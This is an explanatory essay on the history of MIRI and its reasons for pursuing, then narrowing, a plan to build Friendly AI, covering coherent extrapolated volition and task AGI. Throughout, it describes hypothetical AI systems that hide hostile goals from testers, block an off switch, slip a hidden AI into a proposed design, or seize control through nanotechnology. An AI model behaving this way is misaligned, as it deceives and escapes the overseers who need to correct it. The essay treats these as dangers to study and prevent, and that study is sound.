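# Why MIRI gave up on building aligned AGI first, and the reasons it gave

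## What was MIRI, and what did it mean by "Friendly AI"?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger to humanity from AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first it wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Within about three years it had turned to making such an AI safe, and that remained its aim for most of the next two decades. MIRI now says that its efforts failed, that human extinction is the default outcome if the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the safety problem.

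The organisation was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence for its first twelve years. Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point at which minds smarter than ours begin to change the world faster than we can foresee. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, bought the institute's annual conference. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two (MIRI, 2013).

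### The people

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology on Timelines, dates MIRI's founding to 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty. He has shaped the organisation's thinking ever since, though he usually hasn't managed it day to day. When he became chair of the board in 2023, MIRI said the title reflected the influence his views already had on its strategy.

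Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Timelines credits him with making MIRI more professional and shifting it from public outreach towards mathematical research. In May 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna 2015) announced that Muehlhauser was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and that Nate Soares would take over. Soares had been a software engineer at Google. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he is the primary author of most of MIRI's technical agenda on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and decide.

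Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012, straight after a master's degree in engineering, and handled much of its day-to-day management for years. He became chief executive in 2023, when Soares became president. Rob Bensinger, who joined in 2013, works on communications and explains MIRI's research and strategy to outsiders.

### The ideas

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a difficult colleague. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all such tasks. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, and its paper *The Problem* (2024) gives mostly engineering reasons for this. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips,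 whereas the birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain.

An AI is software, so a sufficiently capable one could rewrite itself. If each rewrite makes it better at the next one, the improvements compound, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. A seed AI is a program built to start that process, and it only has to be good enough at AI design to begin improving itself. The first version's goals matter a great deal because the AI will judge every later change by the goals it already has. A mistake in them could therefore persist into a superintelligence that nobody can correct.

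Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI that would have goals good for humanity and keep them as it rewrote itself. The capital F marks a technical term, distinct from ordinary friendliness. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design study, Yudkowsky separated the usual aim of AI research, creating a mind, from the question of whether that mind will benefit the world, and set out to describe an architecture for one that would. The field now calls the underlying problem alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. By MIRI's account, that term came more than a decade after the work began.

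For example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested giving a superintelligence a built-in ability to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and having it value what it recognised. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reprinted Hibbard's indignant reply that a machine better than any human at reading expressions would certainly not be fooled by microscopic pictures.

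But the AI in the story may understand perfectly well that a smiley is not a person, and know what its makers had in mind, and still pursue the pattern they actually built into its goals. Making it more intelligent improves its understanding of the world but doesn't replace the goal.

Today's AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent. A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Gradient descent is a method of setting those parameters. A training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, adjusts them all accordingly, and goes on to the next example. After enough repetitions, the network can be extremely capable. But nobody has written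 its goals into it, and finding out what goals it has, if any, is a research problem.

Yudkowsky (2004) wrote to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and the far future, that Friendly AI meant using only algorithms whose success he could explain, and that every part had to fit into a complete theory. He admitted that he missed the days when he thought he could try promising algorithms on the problem and see what happened.

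### The first reversal

In MIRI's first years, Yudkowsky believed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would also be morally better, so he saw nothing to make safe and every reason to hurry. He described how he came to believe this, and how he stopped, in a detailed and unsparing series of essays in 2008. In them he refers to his former selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001".

The belief had an argument behind it, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed from memory. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. Suppose that it has none. Then no outcome is better than any other, and each has a utility (a number for how good it is) of zero. Write p for the probability that life does have a meaning, and U(a) for the value of an action a in that case. The expected utility of the action is

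p × U(a) + (1 − p) × 0

and since the second term is the same whatever anyone does, it can play no part in a choice. So one should act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed for thousands of years to agree on what the meaning is, which suggests that the question is too hard for them. A superintelligence could find the answer and act on it. Building one must therefore be right, if anything is.

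The argument even included a reply to the fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Either killing everyone would turn out to be right, so no one could object, or nothing is right, so the objection would have no moral basis.

Yudkowsky found many flaws in this argument. The most serious was an assumption he had not noticed making, that "right" meant a consideration so compelling that any mind which understood it would have to obey. If there are no such considerations, a superintelligence cannot get moral instructions from logic, however long it thinks, and will do whatever its design happens to make it do. The people living alongside it could still die, and they would still mind, so the argument had assigned a value of zero to a case in which the catastrophe could happen.

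Yudkowsky came to this indirectly. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2000 it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the new institute, was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky thought it wrong to take his money for a project that ignored his wish to stay alive. He still thought it unlikely that life was meaningless, but he was a perfectionist about his theory and wanted it to cover that possibility. He therefore began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, which made him think about machine morality in enough detail to program it for the first time.

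Adding Friendliness did not at first change the plan. Yudkowsky later said that in 2001 he saw it as something to add just to be sure. In July of that year, a month after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, MIRI formally launched a programming language called Flare, which Timelines describes as an aid to creating a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief because of a story he was writing. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, explained that the story involved an imaginary physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought behind it. He already had two examples of things that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection. The plot device gave him a third, and he then saw that all three were optimisation processes, meaning things that squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

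Nothing in that description mentions wisdom or conscience. An optimiser needs a model that connects actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes, and a different ranking would steer the same machinery somewhere else. When Yudkowsky looked at his 1997 design in this light, he concluded that it would definitely have wiped out the human species, and for no purpose. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools: computers with no programs to run, stored energy with no use. (Presumably a machine waiting for logic to supply its purpose would go on collecting the means in the meantime.)

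In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. He thought it required him to stop and say that he was not ready to write code and did not yet know how to build what he wanted. He found this hard, partly because other people in the field gave credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write some. He also stopped reasoning that a risky project is justified if it is better than its rivals. He now thought that even the best project in the world could kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem does not depend on how good the people attempting it are.

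Yudkowsky wrote his account of how he changed his mind six years later, and its dates are only roughly reliable. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events and of the years, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he could not bear to reread his old writing. A reader who remembered the period commented under *My Naturalistic Awakening* that most of the events had happened about a year earlier than he said.

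The substance of Yudkowsky's account is better supported. In his 2004 message, written much closer to the events, he had already said he was wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He explained that his parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, that he thought this was false of humans, and that in arguing against them he had talked himself into the opposite error about machines. MIRI's cancellation of the Flare project in 2003 also fits his account, since MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around that year.

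MIRI says that its founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. But according to Timelines, it stated its purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The difference is smaller than it looks, because an organisation files its return after the year it covers, and Yudkowsky was in any case thinking about a fallback morality in 2000. Friendliness was probably part of the plan very early on, as insurance, but by 2003 he had come to believe that survival depended on it.

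He expected that someone would sooner or later build a self-improving AI without understanding it, and that this would be easier than building a Friendly one. In the 2004 message, he concluded that someone therefore had to build the Friendly AI first. MIRI spent much of the following two decades working on versions of that idea.

The table below divides MIRI's history into the periods MIRI used in January 2024. MIRI's division only briefly covers 2003 to 2006, when it appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The periods also overlap more than the table suggests, since MIRI says elsewhere that the mathematical research continued to 2018, alongside the newer work that began in 2017.

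| Period | What MIRI mainly did |
|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Set out to speed up smarter-than-human AI, then turned to the alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Built communities concerned with clear reasoning and threats to human survival, among them the blog LessWrong |
| 2013–2016 | Worked on agent foundations and helped an alignment field get started outside MIRI |
| 2017–2020 | Pursued a new, engineering-heavy and largely private set of alignment projects |
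| 2021–2022 | Looked for better plans and published its bleak view of the situation |
| 2023 onward | Put policy and public communication first, seeking an international halt |

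## What was the original plan, and why should a small team have succeeded?

MIRI planned to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it, before anyone else started an intelligence explosion with an AI they did not understand. In a video that appeared on Vimeo in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to "first figure out how to build a Friendly AI" and then to build one, because someone had to do it and that fell to MIRI. A commenter brought up the video under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai, a cryptographer who had argued against the plan since 2004, remarked that it had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier, but that establishing it now took hard-to-find evidence.

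The plan was ambitious for a small charity, and the reasons for it are scattered across a decade of writing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, looked for a clear argument that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably lead to disaster. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he complained that he had to construct the argument himself, even though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

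Put together from Yudkowsky's texts, the case for the whole plan has five premises:

1. Building an AGI depends more on insight than on computing power or the number of staff.
2. A seed AI could improve itself so fast that the first one decides what happens to everybody.
3. Its makers must therefore settle its goals before it starts, and those goals must survive every change it makes to itself.
4. If nobody builds a safe AI first, somebody will build an unsafe one.
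5. Persuading those people to stop, or persuading governments to stop them, is less promising than doing the work.

If all five claims are true, somebody will build a self-improving AI, nobody can prevent it, and everyone will have to live with the goals of the first one. People can then influence only which AI comes first. A small group can hope to do that, because winning the race depends more on understanding than on money, and getting the goals right also takes understanding.

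The argument fails if any of its parts is false. If hardware and staff decide the race to build AGI, a small charity should not enter it. And if the first AI takes decades to become powerful, people will have time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Insight and computing power

Nobody knew in 2001 how much computing power an AGI would need. Yudkowsky thought it probably depended on how clever the researchers were, since people who understood intelligence better could manage with a weaker computer. In *Creating Friendly AI* he pictured the intelligence needed to create an AI as a line, far above human level, that sank slowly as computers improved. Peaks below the line represented the best AI projects of the time. AI would arrive when the line sank to the tallest peak.

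On this view, better hardware helps every project, and the cleverest one builds AGI first. But a small team also faces a deadline, because cleverness matters less as computing power grows.

Yudkowsky saw no reason why faster computers should make it easier to make an AI Friendly. He thought that building an AI on the computers of 2001 would take more genius than making it Friendly, so he hoped that anyone who managed the first could manage the second. As computers got faster, building an AI would become the easier task. Eventually any good hacker would be able to do it, and with enough computing power someone might create an AI by accident. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after AI first became feasible, and that delaying the research would not make it easier.

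He didn't expect safety to slow a project down much, either. His theory predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. A careful team would therefore be only slightly slower than a careless one, and differences in talent or funding would matter more.

All of this was guesswork, and Yudkowsky hedged the assumption most important to a small team, that funding would not matter much more than the researchers' intelligence. If it did, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. MIRI therefore tried to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas while running its own project.

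### The first AI decides

In 2001, Yudkowsky's default scenario was a "hard takeoff", in which a single seed AI goes from modest beginnings to superintelligence within weeks or even hours. It would then potentially have almost absolute physical power over the world.

He gave an example of how a computer program might do this. Commercial laboratories already made DNA to order, and others turned DNA into proteins. An AI that could predict how proteins fold could design proteins that would assemble into molecular machines, and order them. It would have nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule) about as soon as the laboratories could fill the orders.

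He assumed a hard takeoff for two reasons. He thought it was the most likely outcome, and he also thought it was the cautious assumption for an engineer to make. Just as a bridge designer should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, the designer of a Friendly AI should assume that the AI will become very powerful very quickly.

Caution is enough reason to design for a hard takeoff, but the decision to race depends on a hard takeoff being likely. If self-improvement takes years, a second or third project can still change the outcome, so it matters much less who comes first.

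Yudkowsky doubted that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. He imagined each new one running its own territory by its own rules, and compared this to turning over a deck of cards. Most of the AIs might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and swallow everyone not already behind another AI's defences. Even if the defences always held, some ruler could shut himself in with trillions of victims whom nobody could reach.

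He therefore thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become what he called a Sysop, an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked, but harming someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. The programmers would leave the AI to work out whether a Sysop was a good idea, rather than building one in.

### Why testing would not do

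To make a powerful AI safe, its makers have to give it goals that it will itself want to keep. Popular fiction usually relies instead on restraints, such as unbreakable laws or someone standing by to pull the plug. *What is Friendly AI?*, an introductory article, rejected that approach: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Restraints only matter when an AI wants to do something its makers would forbid, and a superintelligence that wants to get round a restraint probably will.

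They would also have to know that they had succeeded. Yudkowsky (2006) discussed how anyone could know this in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it multiplies two numbers. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand.

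Yudkowsky compared some early work on neural networks to alchemy. An alchemist wanted gold and had a recipe, but couldn't explain why it should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Similarly, AI researchers might combine algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole, and assume that the result would be friendly. He wrote that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI was not fatal in itself, as long as people were aware of their ignorance.

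Testing can catch some mistakes, but a test on a weak AI is little evidence of how a strong one will behave. A bridge that holds up a minivan may collapse under a tank. Running a city's traffic lights without incident doesn't show what an AI would do if it could take over the world. An AI with hidden hostile goals might also behave well until it no longer needed to. *Creating Friendly AI* told designers to assume that they could not read the AI's thoughts and that it would probably succeed in hiding such goals.

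Self-modification makes all this much worse, because small risks add up. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and that each rewrite has a probability of 0.999 of leaving its goals intact. If the risks are independent, the probability that the goals survive all the rewrites is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

An AI that preserves its goals in 99.9% of rewrites has an almost two-in-three chance of losing them over 1,000 rewrites. To have a 99% chance of keeping them that long, its chance of failure at each rewrite must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low. It would take some 300,000 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident of it, because n successes with no failures only show, at that confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Those trials would also be of early versions, when the concern is whether later, more capable ones can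 still rewrite themselves safely.

An AI may rewrite itself far more than a thousand times. *Creating Friendly AI* proposed, as one safeguard, a counter that would make the AI slow down and call its programmers once it had made 50,000 improvements without anyone checking. If each rewrite has a 0.999 probability of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 50,000 rewrites is about 2 in 10^22.

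The sum is too high if errors tend to occur together, or if the AI can correct them. In 2001 Yudkowsky was relying on the AI to do this. He thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and wanted an AI that would look for and correct them. But an error in the goals themselves could remove the AI's reason to correct it.

By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted much more certainty. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists several ways to wipe out the human species, including building a system that rewrites itself by trial and error, as evolution does, with nothing to hold its goals fixed. He wanted deductive self-improvement, where the AI in effect proves that a change will preserve its goals before making it. A long proof can be as reliable as a short one if every step is valid, so the risk of losing those goals doesn't build up from one rewrite to the next.

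In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) aimed for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, including how it will rewrite itself. Such guarantees might be possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, even if nobody can guarantee that the AI will succeed. It would be absurd to try to prove that an AI will make the world a better place, because nobody can write down all the relevant facts about the world.

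In 2004 Yudkowsky considered the problem of keeping an AI's goals fixed while it modifies itself "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". MIRI's mathematicians later ran into a logical obstacle in this problem and worked on it for years.

### What the AI should want

A proof that an AI will keep its goals doesn't help if the goals are wrong. Yudkowsky's proposal for the right goals was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI would find out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on that.

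Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done as he asked without really helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to get the box with the diamond.

A similar thing can happen with values. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred became that person, he would be horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky didn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

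CEV was meant to do this for everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed. It would estimate what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also take account of how they would influence one another, since people don't form their values alone in a padded cell. And it would keep track of how far to trust each estimate, using three measures:

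| Measure | What it tells the AI |
|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the person's extrapolated wish is |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now |

Next, the AI would look for wishes that agree, weighing their strength and clarity as well as how many people shared them. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. As an example, Yudkowsky imagined extrapolating people so far that their future selves had an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That wouldn't justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes turned out to be too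 chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to stop safely rather than guess.

Why go to all this trouble, when one could give the AI a list of good principles? Yudkowsky's main objection was that any list would leave most of our values out. Imagine that what humans value is a sum of 245 parts,

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x)

where x is a possible future. (He stressed that human psychology doesn't really work like this.) Ten commandments might give the AI rough copies of the first ten parts. It would then pursue those ten and sacrifice the other 235 whenever that helped. For example, if the list included safety but not liberty, the AI might keep everyone safe by locking them up.

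A list also makes its writers' moral mistakes permanent. People once saw slavery as normal, and our descendants will probably be appalled by something we do. CEV was supposed to predict that reaction and act on it in advance. It could even replace itself if it found that people would prefer some other arrangement. Yudkowsky described it as a way of asking what solution humanity wants, rather than as the solution.

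He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could build one and sincerely feared ruining the future. They would want him to implement the Qur'an, and he would not do it. But they might advise him to distrust his present self, work out what he would think if he were wiser, and include everyone in the world in the calculation. He would give them the same advice, so he thought he should follow it himself.

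Yudkowsky admitted that under CEV, if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to design CEV to prevent it, because that would put his own judgement in place of humanity's. His fallback was a Last Judge, a person who might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI went ahead.

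The paper also did not explain how to build any of this. Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of it within two days of writing it, and said he might drop the whole idea in 2005. He thought the hardest problem was designing any framework for goals that would not automatically kill everyone, rather than choosing what an AI should want. He complained that people preferred arguing about morality because it was more fun. On the SL4 mailing list, he introduced a charge of 10 dollars for 48 hours, or 1,000 dollars until the singularity, for speculating about what CEV would decide.

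### Rivals, governments and smarter people

Yudkowsky expected most AI projects to fail. But there were plenty of "meddling dabblers", as he called them, and Moore's law, the steady growth of cheap computing power, made building AI easier for them every year. He worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. He thought these researchers were much more likely to build AI first, and that if they built it badly, it would kill people just the same.

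Yudkowsky also did not expect AI researchers to deal with safety on their own. They had suffered for making promises before, and he observed in the 2008 chapter that talking openly about human-level AI was already daring in the field. People who went that far tended to congratulate themselves and stop there, and precautions against AI far above human level seemed ridiculous to them.

In 2001, Yudkowsky considered whether society could refuse to develop AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy had recently proposed that "we" give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that there was no "we" able to make such a decision. He suggested that people try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian uses, before claiming they could stop AI worldwide. He argued that a partial ban would leave AI to the countries that ignored it. As computers improved, small groups and finally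 a lone hacker in a basement would be able to build AI.

He thought people found a ban attractive because they could not bear any risk. As an example, he compared a plan with a 20% chance of catastrophe to one with a supposed 5% chance of avoiding the danger entirely, but a 90% chance of catastrophe otherwise. The second plan's total risk of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, but it may still appeal to people who think only about the chance of complete safety.

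This shows why a ban with little chance of success could be worse than a risky project, but not that those were the actual odds. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of how likely MIRI was to succeed.

Yudkowsky was almost as dismissive of regulation. He expected politicians to choose rules that sounded absolute, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and thought such rules would not work. Even good rules would be hard to enforce. If a law required well-organised code, programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers having the most advanced projects. In the 2008 chapter he argued that a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, is still vastly easier to get than a global political change.

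He saw another drawback to delay, because other dangerous technologies were advancing too. He thought a Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than safe nanotechnology would do to make AI safe, so it made sense to tackle AI first.

The alternative he treated most sympathetically was to make people smarter before building a superintelligence. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had named this in 1993 as one of several routes to the singularity. In 2004, Wei Dai suggested that MIRI might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing for the enhancement of human intelligence. Dai later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to delay all serious AI work until they had grown up and could work on the problem.

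Yudkowsky considered enhancing people first but decided against it. A participant in the 2025 discussion called this "a fairly tepid rejection" in which Yudkowsky mainly said that Friendly AI was good too. The participant had the impression at the time that Yudkowsky approved of enhancement and just happened to be working on something else. Dai suspected, without direct evidence, that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for building a Friendly AI directly had discouraged others from pursuing enhancement. Yudkowsky had rejected giving up AI more firmly, calling it "implausible to the point of impossibility".

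By 2011, most of MIRI's activity was far removed from building an AI, which would have to wait for the theory. Its strategic plan that year had three parts: solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attracting people and money through things like LessWrong and the annual conference, and running the organisation better.

Yudkowsky still described the aim the same way two years later, although by then MIRI had changed its mission statement to say it would build an AI only "as necessary". In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he told the grant-maker's representatives that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". His own next task was to write up a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

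## How did the plan shrink, and did MIRI mean to build the AI itself?

Between 2013 and 2017, MIRI's plan shrank in two ways. MIRI stopped promising to build a Friendly AI and began saying that some sufficiently careful project should do it. It also stopped hoping that the first AGI would be a sovereign, meaning an AI that acts on its own judgement over the whole future. Instead, it wanted an AGI that would do a limited job under human direction.

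### Who would build it

MIRI's stated purpose had already become more modest by 2010. According to Timelines, the purpose by then was to develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI, rather than to create one. MIRI rewrote its bylaws in early 2013, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, explained the new wording in a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). MIRI's purpose was now to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

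This was a compromise between Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or at least a "functional equivalent" of MIRI, creating the Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try, and hoped it would never have to. He noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building AI first. But he kept the option open because he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to develop the mathematics in time.

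That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended their strategy to three friendly sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript.

Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI was mainly planning to build its own Friendly AI or to produce research that anyone could use. In the transcript, Yudkowsky said the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it would have to happen in a project that was far more worried about safety than any that then existed, and that had worked that way from the start. He said he had never had much hope of going to some random AGI project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and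 handing over results that would make its AI safe.

Yudkowsky reasoned that designers who begin with a Friendly architecture can be relaxed about many of the parts. For example, it doesn't matter where a mathematical proof comes from if another part of the system can check it. But they have to be strict about anything that lets the AI change itself, because one error there can permanently distort its purpose. Someone who began by combining whatever worked might later salvage some pieces for a Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to the resulting system.

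Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed to become a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable" objection that a nonprofit could hardly build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't really think in those terms, and said he saw a problem and tried to pull resources towards it.

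Yudkowsky did argue against a big public field, though. He expected only 10% of the work to be about the AI's goals. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that those goals kept working as it improved itself. A public field of Friendly AI would therefore mostly publish instructions for building AGI. He said he would be much more enthusiastic if he could picture a way for everyone to know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

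By the end of 2013, MIRI had dropped its formal commitment to build the AI, but Yudkowsky's reasoning still implied that a small, closed and unusually careful group should build it, and MIRI was the obvious example of such a group.

### A less ambitious AI

Yudkowsky was also becoming less ambitious about what the first AI should do. He told the others that coherent extrapolated volition, his scheme for an AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes, was "kind of already off to the side" because it was too difficult for now.

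He could imagine an interim stage at which designers more or less knew what such an AI looked like but didn't trust themselves to get it right on the first attempt, so they would weaken the design and put people in the loop. He thought they should use whatever power this gave them to get out of the interim stage, not to "immediately go off and optimize the galaxy". MIRI's later strategy is a more detailed version of this idea.

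But Yudkowsky distrusted anyone who proposed a limited AI as a way to avoid the hard problems. Karnofsky had suggested an AI that would work like Google Maps: it would propose plans, and people would decide whether to follow them. Yudkowsky imagined asking it to design a protein facility for curing malaria. The design would work, but it would contain a small new AI, labelled as a "malaria efficiency cure efficiency enhancer", with an explanation too long for anyone to follow, and people would use the design anyway.

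Amodei didn't see how this could escape notice. A world with the extra AI would soon look very different from one without it, so people could ask the system what it predicted and find out. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he thought, it would be because AIs were easier to see into than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate.

They also argued about an off switch. Suppose an AI wants to stack red blocks as high as possible. It can't stack blocks when it is off, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the off button. Steinhardt proposed an AI that would build the highest stack it could, with an unbreakable rule to shut down whenever a certain signal came on. Yudkowsky pointed out that this AI would obey the rule and still stop anyone from turning on the signal. Steinhardt agreed, but thought researchers would have to solve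 several other problems before they could make progress on this one. The problem matters a good deal for a limited AI, whose safety depends partly on people being able to stop and correct it.

In April 2014, MIRI still described its core challenge as "the design of stably self-improving AIs with desirable goals" (MIRI, 2014). The alternative appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky wrote extensively about alignment in the following years.

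Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a limited amount of effort. If someone asks it to paint a car pink, it should paint one car pink and stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign.

It is hard to specify a task so that an AI stops once the task is done. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the car is pink and 0 if it isn't. It gains nothing by painting a second car, but if it maximises its expected score, it still gains a little by raising its chance of success from 99% to 99.99%, perhaps by guarding the car so that nobody can repaint it. Arbital therefore lists "mild optimization", or getting an AI not to try too hard, among the problems that a task AGI leaves open. Another is "low impact", which means getting the AI to do the job while changing as little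 else as possible.

Even so, Yudkowsky thought a task AGI might be easier to align for several reasons. It can ask its users what they meant, before and during the job, if it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its jobs are limited in space and time. Describing what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but probably simpler than describing everything people value.

A task AGI also doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, summed up the advantage as "don't run the search". Designers of an unlimited AI have to make sure that every search it runs returns a safe answer. If a limited AI can do its job without thinking about human psychology, for example, its designers may be able to leave that search out. But more power helps with nearly any job, so the designers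 would have to suppress the AI's reasons for seeking it in many different places. An AI with general abilities can also often work out a particular skill that its designers tried to withhold.

According to Arbital, building a task AGI instead of a sovereign might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky still advised people to think about sovereigns first, so that they would draw up a full list of the dangers and could then check which ones a more limited design avoided.

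The drawback of the change was what Arbital calls moral hazard. CEV was meant partly to prevent a fight over the AI, but a task AGI does what its users tell it, so they can be tempted to misuse it every time they give an order. The makers of a sovereign face that temptation only while they are building it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with MIRI on mathematical logic, doubted that the limits added much safety. In the comments under the article, he asked readers to imagine changing any safe task AGI so that it usually predicted what a person would say and only occasionally asked them. He argued that the altered system could fail catastrophically only if the original would have done so too, or if it mispredicted a person's answer. Most wrong predictions would lead to ordinary mistakes, and predicting that people will not give an order that gets them killed does not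 take a subtle grasp of human values. A system that had to ask people about every significant decision would soon be hopelessly slow.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming most of the problem was already solved. Even if an AI predicted perfectly which proposals people would approve, a hard search might lead it to one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He put the chance that a sovereign was a lot harder to build than a task AGI at more than 50%, which is not very confident for a belief on which a strategy rests. He also gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty being in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case a task AGI would be hardly any easier to build.

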